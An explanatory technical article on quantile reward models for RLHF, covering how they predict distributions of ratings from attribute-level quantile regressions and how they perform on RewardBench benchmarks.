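# Quantile Reward Models: predicting a distribution of rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback

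## Why one score per response can be too little

A quantile reward model (QRM) predicts a distribution of possible rewards for a language model's response, whereas an ordinary reward model predicts one number. It is a component for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to write responses that people would rate highly. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, September 2024) introduced the method.

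### The three stages of RLHF

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on prompts paired with good responses, which makes those responses more probable. Both later stages often start from the resulting model.

The second stage produces the reward model. People, or other AI models standing in for them, look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model $r$ takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two such numbers into the probability that the response $y^+$ beats the response $y^-$:

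$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}}$$

Only the difference between the two rewards matters here. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding 100 to every reward would change nothing. Training then minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over the choices people made:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -r(x,y^+) + \log\left(e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}\right)$$

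The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. In the second case, training raises the preferred response's reward relative to the other's.

In the third stage the fine-tuned language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Reward alone is a poor guide, because a language model can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. The objective therefore subtracts a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{ref}$, which is usually the model from the first stage:

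$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) \right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, $D_{KL}$ measures how far its output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. In this last stage, the language model learns about human judgment only through $r$, which is a single number for each response.

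### What the average hides

Suppose five people score near-identical responses on a scale from 0 to 1, and give 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. A model trained to minimize squared error with a single number would predict the mean, 0.62, which nobody gave. Five other people might give 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.65 to a response they all found middling, and the mean would again be 0.62. Reinforcement learning would treat the two cases as equally good. Predicting the median wouldn't solve the problem in the first case either, because a median of 0.9 hides the two low scores.

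Raters split into two camps on roughly a quarter of the responses examined in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), where several people rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. The ratings spread by 2 points or more on 43% of responses, fell into separate clusters on 28%, and included both low and high scores on 24%. On more than half of the responses, raters were within a point of each other. How often raters disagree also depends heavily on what they are asked. In a second dataset, where people compared pairs of responses, 87% of the examples had fully consistent judgments about harmlessness.

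*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists differences in expertise, attention, values and consistency as reasons raters disagree. One rater may give a response 0.2 after skimming it, while another gives it 0.2 because they object to it on principle. A reward model given only the scores cannot distinguish these two cases.

Dataset builders often remove disagreement before training begins. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3, with no option to call a tie. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.489 on a statistic that reaches 1 when raters agree perfectly. The team then kept the three most similar judgments for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three lay more than two points apart, and dropped a further 22% of the samples because the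 average rounded to zero. This raised agreement to 0.878. Such filtering makes sense if each pair has a right answer that careless raters miss, but it hides real differences in preference if the raters want different things. Dorka takes the second view, arguing that when preferences conflict, it is no longer clear what a "correct" label would be.

### From pairwise choices to rated attributes

Pairwise choices lose information even when everyone agrees. Many preference datasets began as absolute ratings, which their makers reduced to a winner and a loser. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that a pair with scores of 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair with scores of 2 and 3. Training then pushes down the reward model's score for a good response that narrowly lost, just as it does for a terrible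 one.

Collecting many votes on each pair recovers only some of this. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, note that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two rewards. If three of five people prefer response A, the model learns a gap of about 0.4. It would learn the same gap if all five were nearly indifferent and chose A slightly more often than not.

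Votes and averages can also rank responses in opposite orders. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give the example of a college admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If, for illustration, 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant, while 20% are poor and gain 10, the average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, yet 80% of comparisons go against mentioning it. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry training ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others, whenever raters are influenced by something missing from the reward model's input. Least-squares regression on absolute scores converges to the average value instead. The paper does not treat the average as a complete solution, because it can favor the people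 with the most extreme preferences, which is also dangerous.

QRM builds on the regression approach. Raters score each response on several attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and the model learns to predict the scores. With $M$ attributes, and with $l_i$ as the label for attribute $i$, training minimizes

$$\sum_{(x,y,l)} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left(f_\theta(x,y)_i - l_i\right)^2$$

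where $f_\theta(x,y)_i$ is the model's prediction for that attribute. A weighted sum then combines the predictions into one reward.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues ran the first comparison of regression on ratings and Bradley-Terry training on preferences that used the same prompts and responses for both, with labels suited to each. The two approaches scored about the same on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. Regression models reached 92.4 and 93.0, and Bradley-Terry models between 91.5 and 92.7. The best results, up to 94.1, came from Bradley-Terry training that started from a trained regression model. Their data suggest that the two kinds of label might complement each other because preferences can capture distinctions too fine for a five-point scale. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently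 preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

ArmoRM, the direct predecessor of QRM, also uses both kinds of label. Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model that had already been trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model. This backbone takes the prompt and response and produces a vector of features at the last token. A linear regression, fitted to ratings from eight datasets, maps that vector to scores for 19 attributes. Because the backbone never changes, its features only need to be computed once, and the regression runs on a CPU.

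A second step reduces the 19 numbers to one. A small gating network reads the backbone's features for the prompt alone and returns 19 weights, none negative, that sum to 1. The final reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y)$$

with $g_i$ as the weight of attribute $i$ and $r'_i$ as its predicted score after a correction for length. The correction is there because most attributes rise with verbosity. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute, and chooses the multiple so that the correlation between the two disappears on a reference dataset. The gating network learns from pairwise choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, while the backbone and the regression stay fixed.

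Weighting by prompt means the same scores can produce different rewards for different prompts. For example, a response might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, ignoring other attributes. On a math question, the network might put a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, for a reward of 0.84. On a request that invites dangerous advice, it might put 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on safety, for a reward of 0.42.

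ArmoRM thus shows that this response is helpful but unsafe, but it doesn't show disagreement about a single attribute. If the five raters had been scoring helpfulness, ArmoRM's regression would still push its prediction toward 0.62. QRM keeps the two-step design but replaces each attribute's single number with 19 quantiles, each a value below which a given fraction of the scores should lie.

### Disagreement and ignorance

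A spread in predicted rewards may reflect the raters or the model. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the judgments themselves. If 40% of all possible raters dislike a certain kind of response, ten thousand more labels will leave the split at 40 to 60. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's own ignorance. Five labels cannot reveal whether the share of dissatisfied raters is really 40%, or 20%, or 60%, and more labels would settle it. A standard identity adds the two together, with $X$ as the input, $Y$ as the label and $\theta$ as the model parameters that the data leave uncertain:

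$$\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X] = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X;\theta]\big] + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X;\theta]\big]$$

The first term is epistemic uncertainty, which is how much the average prediction changes from one plausible model to another. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, which is the variation that remains within each model.

Dorka states that QRM models aleatoric uncertainty. Ensembles, the most common way to add uncertainty estimates to a reward model, measure epistemic uncertainty instead. They train several reward models from different random starting points and measure how much the predictions differ. Given plenty of labels like the five above, every member of a regression ensemble would learn to predict 0.62, so the ensemble would show almost no uncertainty about a response that divides its raters. A model of rater disagreement can fail in the opposite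 way, by predicting a neat distribution for a kind of prompt that hardly appeared in its training data.

*RewardUQ* (ETH Zurich, February 2026) compares four methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty. Two use ensembles, one of small prediction layers on a shared backbone and the other of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights throughout the network. The third switches off random features at prediction time and measures how much the reward changes. The fourth uses a Bayesian linear layer, which has a probability distribution over its weights. No method was consistently best. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most, and methods that use fixed features did much better when the backbone had already gone through reward-model training. *RewardUQ* did not test QRM, but QRM's backbone has had this training.

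The comparison depends on *RewardUQ*'s assumption that the reward of a response is fixed and that all the randomness is in people's choices between responses. Someone using QRM would have to reject this assumption, because it leaves no aleatoric uncertainty in the reward for QRM's spread to measure. The repeated ratings in *Diffusion Reward Models* don't fit the assumption well either. Noisy raters could explain some of the responses that drew both low and high scores, but such responses make up a quarter of the data, and it seems strained to assume that each has a single true helpfulness.

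### Two earlier reward distributions

Reward models that output a distribution existed before QRM. Dorka's paper cites two, Distributional Preference Learning (DPL) and the Distributional Preference Reward Model (DPRM), neither of which uses attribute regression.

DPL learns from pairwise choices alone. For each response, it predicts either a mean and a variance or a set of probabilities over evenly spaced reward values, and it is trained to make the observed choices likely. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend the spread to capture influences on raters that are missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is, and say that it does not represent uncertainty from limited data. They also used the low end of the distribution to make a reward model less prone to favor jailbroken responses, which are harmful answers to prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards.

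Choices alone put a limit on what such a model can learn, however. In the mean-and-variance version, the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give 76%. Means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10 give 76% as well. Fang and colleagues prove the general point: multiply every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive constant, and all the predicted choices stay the same. A DPL model may still rank responses by how divisive they are, since that rescaling preserves the order, but its spread has no fixed unit.

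Coarse absolute labels are enough to give rewards a unit. Fang and colleagues show that two thresholds are enough to determine a normal distribution. If a response has an 84% chance of exceeding a quality level of 2 and a 16% chance of exceeding 4, its mean quality must be 3 and its standard deviation about 1. QRM starts from ratings on a fixed scale, so its attribute quantiles already have a unit.

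*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents DPRM, a reward model that predicts what share of raters would put a response into each of six categories. The categories combine three levels of helpfulness with harmless or harmful. The researchers trained the model with an optimal-transport loss, which penalizes a share placed in the wrong category more heavily the further that category's reward is from the right one. Because they lacked real crowd data, they had a commercial language model play various personas and supply the labels. For reinforcement learning, they reduced the predicted distribution to its mean.

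DPL relies solely on preference data and maximizes the likelihood that the preferred response ranks higher. Dorka describes DPRM the same way, but DPRM is trained on judgments of single responses, and its loss compares shares of raters without ranking any pair. DPRM is therefore closer to QRM than Dorka's description suggests, although it lacks QRM's separate distribution for each numerically rated attribute and the network that weights those attributes by prompt.

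## How QRM builds a reward distribution

QRM first uses quantile regression to fit 19 quantiles for each rated attribute, then trains a gating network to combine them into one final set.

### Fitting a quantile

The quantile function $Q(\tau)$ takes a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and returns the smallest value that at least a fraction $\tau$ of the distribution does not exceed. If $F(z)$ is the probability of a value no higher than $z$, then

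$$Q(\tau) = \inf\{z : F(z) \geq \tau\}$$

The five raters gave scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Two fifths of these scores are no higher than 0.2, so $Q$ is 0.2 for every level up to 0.4 and 0.9 for every level above it. The position of the jump shows what share of the raters gave each score.

To find these values, quantile regression replaces squared error with a lopsided loss, usually called the pinball loss. For a label $l$ and a prediction $q$, it is

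$$\psi_\tau(l - q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,|l - q| & \text{if } l \geq q \\ (1-\tau)\,|l - q| & \text{if } l < q \end{cases}$$

At level 0.25, the loss multiplies the distance to each label by 0.25 if the label is above the prediction and by 0.75 if it is below. With two labels at 0.2 and three at 0.9, predicting 0.2 gives a total loss of 0.525, because three labels are 0.7 above it. Predicting 0.9 gives 1.05, because two labels are 0.7 below it. Predicting 0.5 gives 0.75, so 0.2 is the best of the three. At level 0.5, both weights are 0.5, and predicting 0.9 gives a lower loss (0.7) than predicting 0.2 (1.05).

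Raising the prediction lowers the loss by $\tau$ per unit for every label above it and increases the loss by $1-\tau$ per unit for every label below it. These effects cancel when a fraction $\tau$ of the labels lies below the prediction, which is the definition of the $\tau$-quantile. In the example, the best prediction changes from 0.2 to 0.9 as $\tau$ rises past 0.4.

Adding up the loss over many quantile levels gives a score for the whole distribution. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) shows that this sum approximates the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure of forecast quality. On average, no forecast scores better than the true distribution, so a model can't lower its expected loss by overstating or understating the spread of the labels.

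In practice, the regression estimates the spread from how labels vary among responses with similar features, because it is not given five scores for each response. That variation does not necessarily come from disagreement between raters.

### 361 small regressions

QRM's backbone is FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the same Bradley-Terry reward model that ArmoRM uses. It turns a prompt and response into a feature vector $h(x,y)$. Dorka fits a separate linear regression on that vector for each attribute $m$ and each level $\tau_k$:

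$$Q_m(\tau_k) = w_{m,k}^\top h(x,y)$$

The quantile levels run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each of the 19 attributes needs a separate regression at each of the 19 levels, which makes 361 regressions. Dorka used *QuantileRegressor* from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, which fits one level at a time. It adds an L1 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. Dorka set the penalty's strength to 0.003.

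The ratings come from eight datasets, the same ones as for ArmoRM:

| Dataset | Examples | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | safety |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
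| Prometheus | 200,000 | one overall score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | one score from a judge model |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | instruction following, shared with UltraFeedback |

To save computing time, Dorka used at most 60,000 examples per attribute. Going by the dataset sizes, the cap affects only UltraFeedback and Prometheus, where it discards 70% or more of the ratings.

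All labels are scaled to between 0 and 1. UltraFeedback's five-step ratings become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. BeaverTails has a yes-or-no safety label, so its quantiles should jump from 0 to 1. If 12% of the labels for some kind of response were "unsafe", the 0.05 and 0.10 quantiles should be 0 and the other 17 should be 1. A linear regression can only approximate this jump, and it can predict values below 0 or above 1.

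Most attributes are also fitted on a single dataset. The readability regressions, for example, are fitted only on answers to coding tasks, but the model still computes a readability distribution for a poem. It relies on the gating network to give that distribution little weight.

Dorka then applies ArmoRM's correction for length, which subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute, and adjusts the quantile estimates "accordingly". Dorka doesn't specify the method. Subtracting the same amount from all 19 quantiles would shift the distribution without changing its width, while subtracting the verbosity quantile at the matching level would usually make it narrower.

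QRM's mean for an attribute is the average of 19 linear functions, which is itself linear, so it has the same mathematical form as ArmoRM's prediction. Since QRM's formula for the score is no more flexible, if QRM ranks responses better than ArmoRM, it must be because training found better weights.

### Weighting the attributes

The gating network reads the backbone's features at the point where the prompt ends. The backbone processes text from left to right, so these features cannot depend on the response, and a single pass through the backbone supplies both the prompt features and the features for the regressions. The network has three hidden layers and a final softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. With $g_m$ as the weight of attribute $m$, the final quantiles are

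$$Q_{mix}(\tau_k) = \sum_{m=1}^{19} g_m\, Q_m(\tau_k)$$

QRM thus averages the nineteen 0.05 quantiles into one 0.05 quantile, the nineteen 0.10 quantiles into one 0.10 quantile, and so on.

This step trains only the gating network, using about a million pairs of responses from ten preference datasets. Some of these datasets also supplied ratings for the regressions, while others, such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF, contain only choices between responses. The Bradley-Terry loss needs one number per response, so QRM uses the mean of the final distribution, estimated by averaging the 19 quantiles.

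Unscaled rewards between 0 and 1 suit that loss poorly, because even the largest possible gap, 1, would give a probability of only 73%. In ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues therefore multiply the rewards by a learned factor that starts at 100, so that a gap of 0.03 initially gives 95%. Dorka follows their approach to training the gating network but uses a learning rate of 0.0003 instead of 0.001 and three passes through the data, or roughly 3,000 steps, instead of 10,000 steps. ArmoRM and QRM therefore differ in more than their use of quantiles.

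The spread of the attributes plays no part in this second step. Averaging over levels and then over attributes gives the same number as averaging in the other order, so the reward used in training is

$$R = \sum_{m=1}^{19} g_m\, \hat\mu_m, \qquad \hat\mu_m = \frac{1}{19}\sum_{k=1}^{19} Q_m(\tau_k)$$

The training loss for the weights uses only the attribute means $\hat\mu_m$. If two attributes always had the same mean, but raters agreed about one and were sharply divided over the other, moving weight between them would change the width of the final distribution without changing this loss. The pinball loss trains each attribute's quantiles to be accurate, but nothing in training penalizes the combined distribution for having the wrong width.

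### Averaging quantiles is not mixing distributions

In a figure caption, Dorka calls the final output a "mixture distribution". In statistics, a mixture averages probabilities:

$$F(z) = \sum_{m=1}^{19} g_m\, F_m(z)$$

QRM computes each quantile of the final distribution by averaging the attributes' quantiles, weighted by the gating weights. The result can be very different from a mixture, which picks an attribute at random, with the gating weights as probabilities, and then draws a score from that attribute's distribution. Suppose helpfulness is certain to be 0.9, safety is certain to be 0.1, and each has a weight of one half. Every helpfulness quantile is 0.9 and every safety quantile is 0.1, so every final quantile is 0.5. A mixture would put half the probability at 0.9 and half at 0.1. The mean is 0.5 in both cases, but QRM's output is the same as for a response certain to score 0.5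 on both attributes.

Forecasters know this distinction well because they often merge several predictions of the same quantity. In *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, Taylor and Meng (2023) illustrate it with two bell curves centered on −0.15 and 0.15, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging the probabilities gives a curve with two peaks and a standard deviation of about 0.18. Averaging the quantiles gives a single bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the disagreement between the forecasts does not add to the spread.

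The two methods always produce the same mean, and averaging quantiles never produces the wider distribution, a result that Fakoor and colleagues credit to Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013). *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces the difference to disagreement between the means, which adds spread only when one averages probabilities. For bell curves with means $\mu_m$ and standard deviations $\sigma_m$, the variances are

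$$\text{mixture: } \sum_m g_m \sigma_m^2 + \sum_m g_m(\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2 \qquad \text{quantile average: } \Big(\sum_m g_m \sigma_m\Big)^2$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the weighted mean. The term $(\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$, which measures how far apart the attributes are, has no counterpart in the quantile average.

The final distribution does keep the spread within an attribute, but shrinks it. Suppose the five raters were scoring helpfulness, so that eight of its 19 quantiles are 0.2 and eleven are 0.9, while safety is certain to be 0.9. With equal weights, the final distribution has eight quantiles at 0.55 and eleven at 0.9. The two groups of raters are still visible, but the gap between them shrinks from 0.7 to 0.35. If helpfulness had a weight of 0.1, the gap would be 0.07 and easy to miss.

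QRM's formula is still valid, and for some purposes it is better than a mixture. Suppose every user gives helpfulness and safety the same weights as the formula, and those weights are equal. A response that scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other is then worth 0.5 to every user, and a mixture would wrongly show disagreement among them. The formula gives the distribution of the weighted sum of the attributes, assuming that a rater who is harsh about one attribute is equally harsh about the others, so that someone at the 10th percentile for helpfulness is also at the 10th percentile for safety.

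That assumption gives the widest distribution the weighted sum could have. Suppose half of raters give a response 0 for helpfulness and half give it 1, with the same split for safety, and the two attributes are weighted equally. QRM would put half the probability at 0 and half at 1. But if the raters who give 0 for safety are the ones who give 1 for helpfulness, every rater's weighted sum is 0.5. QRM cannot tell these cases apart because it fits each attribute separately and largely on different data. Its final distribution is therefore too narrow for a mixture and may be too wide for a weighted sum.

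A mixture would be the right model if people had different priorities, with half of them judging only helpfulness and half only safety. This is much closer to Dorka's argument for QRM, that conflicting preferences should appear as "different modes in a multimodal distribution". QRM can show such modes when people disagree about how helpful a response is, but not when they disagree about whether helpfulness matters more than safety. Much real disagreement about chatbots is of the second kind.

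Research on forecasting doesn't establish which method QRM should use. Taylor and Meng report that quantile averaging did better on some tasks but often gave distributions that were too narrow on others. Their results also come from combining several forecasts of a single quantity that was later measured, such as an electricity price. QRM combines distributions for different quantities, such as helpfulness and safety, and none of its training datasets records an overall reward to check the combined distribution against.

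Ordinary averages of rewards have the same weakness. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra use the term "constraint neglect" for cases where a high score on one objective makes up for a serious failure on another. To prevent this, they penalize the variance between the rewards for different objectives. QRM's final quantiles would not be enough to compute that penalty, because the averaging has already removed that variance.

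### Quantiles in the wrong order

The 0.10 quantile cannot be lower than the 0.05 quantile, but each regression is fitted separately, so the predicted quantiles can come out in the wrong order. Suppose that with a single feature $h$, the predicted 0.05 quantile is $0.1 + 0.5h$ and the predicted 0.10 quantile is $0.2 + 0.3h$. At $h = 0$ the values are 0.1 and 0.2, which are in the right order. At $h = 1$ they are 0.6 and 0.5. The reward would then have a 10% chance of falling below 0.5 but only a 5% chance of falling below 0.6, so the probability of it landing between them would be −5%.

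Statisticians call this quantile crossing, and it can be common. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) reports a rate above 80% of observations for some difficult data, counting an observation if any two neighboring quantiles are out of order. QRM has 18 neighboring pairs per attribute, any of which could cross. Dorka does not report a crossing rate. The correction for length could cause more crossing if it subtracts verbosity quantiles level by level. For example, subtracting half of the verbosity quantiles 0.2 and 0.8 from the helpfulness quantiles 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.3 and 0.2, which are out of order.

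A standard fix is to sort the values, which *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (2007) developed as "rearrangement". *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) objects that the sorted values no longer minimize the original loss. That seems a weak reason not to sort, since Fakoor and colleagues prove that sorting never increases the pinball loss for any label, and strictly lowers it whenever the order changes. The paper's stronger objection is that a model whose output needs sorting has predicted quantiles that no probability distribution could have. Adding a constraint during fitting can also prevent crossing, but this takes more computation and guarantees the right order only at the points where the constraint is imposed.

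The code released with two later versions of QRM does neither. It multiplies the features by the fitted weights, combines the attributes and returns the 19 values without sorting them.

Crossing does limited damage because QRM's score is an average, so sorting the quantiles changes neither the score nor any ranking based on it. Crossing matters when someone uses a particular quantile, such as by treating the value labeled 0.05 as a near-worst case. Sorting the 19 final values takes one line of code. Sorting each attribute's quantiles before averaging would be more thorough, since two crossings in opposite directions can cancel out in the average and leave a distribution that looks fine.

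### What the released models return

The model card for the original version, which Dorka now marks as old, includes a demonstration. The prompt is a question about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and the response is that opinions differ. The model returns the mean of the reward distribution as a score, along with the 19 quantiles from 0.05 to 0.95.

Later versions return the same two outputs but use different backbones. One uses Skywork's Llama-3.1 reward model and keeps all 19 attributes. For a larger, 27-billion-parameter version based on Google's Gemma 2, Dorka cut the attributes to the five in HelpSteer2: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. That version has no safety attribute, so its distribution can show a split over safety only where the split affects one of these five ratings.

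In the code for the Gemma version and for a five-attribute Llama version, the score and the quantiles are on different scales. The code computes the score as the sum of the weighted attribute means, as the formula requires. For the quantiles, it takes the mean over the five weighted attributes instead of the sum, so every quantile is a fifth of its proper value. A response with a score of 0.60 would have quantiles that average 0.12. The error doesn't affect the quantiles' order, and multiplying them by five corrects it. It would matter if someone chose a threshold based on the scores and applied it to the quantiles.

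The same code also returns the mean of each attribute and the gating weights, which are enough to measure the conflict between attributes that is lost in averaging. For the response with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, all 19 quantiles are identical, but the weighted variance of the attribute means is 0.16, a standard deviation of 0.4.

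## What the tests show about accuracy and disagreement

Most of the published evidence on QRM comes from RewardBench. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and the model gets the item right if it scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Some pairs have a subtle but verifiable reason for the choice, such as a bug or an incorrect fact, so they test how well a model detects errors more than how well its scores match anyone's tastes.

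### RewardBench in 2024

Dorka reports results for four categories and leaves out a fifth, Prior Sets, because earlier researchers had found flaws in it. The paper mainly compares QRM with three models: ArmoRM, the Bradley-Terry model that ArmoRM and QRM both use as a backbone, and Nemotron-4 340B, which has more than 40 times as many parameters as QRM.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Score in Dorka's table | Average of the four |
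|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry backbone | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 84.7 |
| ArmoRM | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| QRM | 97.2 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 98.0 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 92.2 | 92.0 |

The backbone's score of 83.6 matches the ArmoRM paper but not the average of its own category scores. Wang and colleagues counted Prior Sets at half weight in that paper, and the backbone's 74.9 on Prior Sets pulls its average down to 83.6. Dorka's scores for a 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model and two GPT-4 judges have the same problem. On the four categories alone, they would be 88.8, 85.9 and 84.7 instead of 86.3, 84.2 and 83.3. QRM therefore leads its backbone by 6.5 points, not 7.6.

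Nemotron's small mismatch has a different cause. The total and the category scores in Dorka's table probably come from different evaluations. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists slightly different Safety and Reasoning scores for Nemotron, 92.2 and 93.6, and with these the average across all categories matches the total of 92.2.

QRM scores 6.5 points higher than the backbone, and ArmoRM already scored 6.1 points higher. The remaining 0.4 is a net gain: QRM improves on ArmoRM in Chat Hard (1.7), Reasoning (0.7) and Chat (0.3) but loses 1.1 points on Safety. Dorka reports no error bars or repeated runs, so it is hard to know whether a second training run would show the same pattern. In a category of 500 pairs, 1.7 points would be eight or nine pairs.

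Dorka suspects that QRM does better because conflicting labels don't disrupt its training. This is plausible because a few stray ratings pull a squared-error fit toward them but barely move most of the quantiles. But QRM also differs from ArmoRM in its L1 penalty, its cap on training examples and its gating schedule, and any of these could account for the 0.4-point gain. Retraining ArmoRM with the same settings would isolate the effect of the quantiles, but Dorka doesn't report such an experiment.

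RewardBench could not have tested the distribution because it uses only the mean. Replacing all 19 quantiles of every response with their average would leave QRM's score at 91.2. Dorka acknowledges that the method's main advantage should appear when a downstream step uses the rest of the distribution.

### Later releases and their backbones

The later versions of QRM score higher, but they also start from stronger reward models, which the developer Skywork trained. In a RewardBench table from October 2024, Skywork lists QRM-Llama3.1-8B at 93.1 and its backbone at 92.5. QRM gains 2.4 points on Chat Hard and 1.5 on Safety, but loses 1.4 on Chat and 0.4 on Reasoning. The original QRM also gained on Chat Hard but lost on Safety, though it was compared with ArmoRM, while the later version is compared with its backbone.

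Skywork's training data included 4,957 pairs that overlapped heavily with RewardBench prompts. QRM-Llama3.1-8B's backbone and gating network were both trained on that data. Skywork removed the pairs and retrained its models, and Dorka built QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 on the cleaned data and the retrained backbone. The overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the scores much, since Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model rose from 92.5 to 93.1 after the cleaning, and its 27-billion-parameter model from 93.8 to 94.3. Retraining on slightly less data raised the smaller backbone's score by as much as adding QRM had.

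QRM-Gemma-2-27B uses the cleaned 27-billion-parameter model as its backbone. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that QRM-Gemma-2-27B ranked third on RewardBench in September 2025 and its backbone ranked fourth.

By then many models were scoring close to the maximum. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by offering four responses instead of two, with only one correct in most categories, so guessing gives 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users. The six categories are factuality, precise instruction following, math, safety, focus (spotting off-topic answers) and ties. Ties questions have several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and a good model should prefer every correct answer to every wrong one without strongly favoring one correct answer over another. Models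 score about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

| Test | QRM version | QRM | Its backbone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | original, Llama-3 8B | 91.2 | 84.7 | +6.5 |
| RewardBench | Llama3.1-8B | 93.1 | 92.5 | +0.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 70.7 | 71.7 | −1.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 75.3 | +1.4 |

QRM-Gemma-2-27B came second in the main table of *RewardBench 2*, half a point behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its backbone already had most of that accuracy. In the focus category, the Gemma version of QRM scored 3.7 points above its backbone, while the Llama version scored 5.0 points below its own. ArmoRM scored 66.5.

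The original QRM's large gain probably didn't recur because the Skywork backbones had less left to learn. Skywork used ArmoRM's scores to select part of its training data, and Dorka trained the later gating networks on the same collection of pairs Skywork had used for the backbones.

*Probing Preference Representations* (November 2025) reports less favorable results. Its benchmark scores reward models on six dimensions, including harmlessness, helpfulness and correctness. On the benchmark's hard version, QRM-Gemma-2-27B averages 63.4 against 67.7 for its backbone, and the Llama v2 model averages 64.5 against 66.5. These gaps are odd because Dorka froze the backbones, so the scores should be nearly identical if the probes read the backbone's features. The gaps may be due more to how the test loads or trains each model than to QRM.

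A difference of a point or two on such benchmarks may also matter little in practice. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses, and the results correlated strongly (0.87) with RewardBench 2 scores. But when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good language models. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different base models, even if the reward model had a top score.

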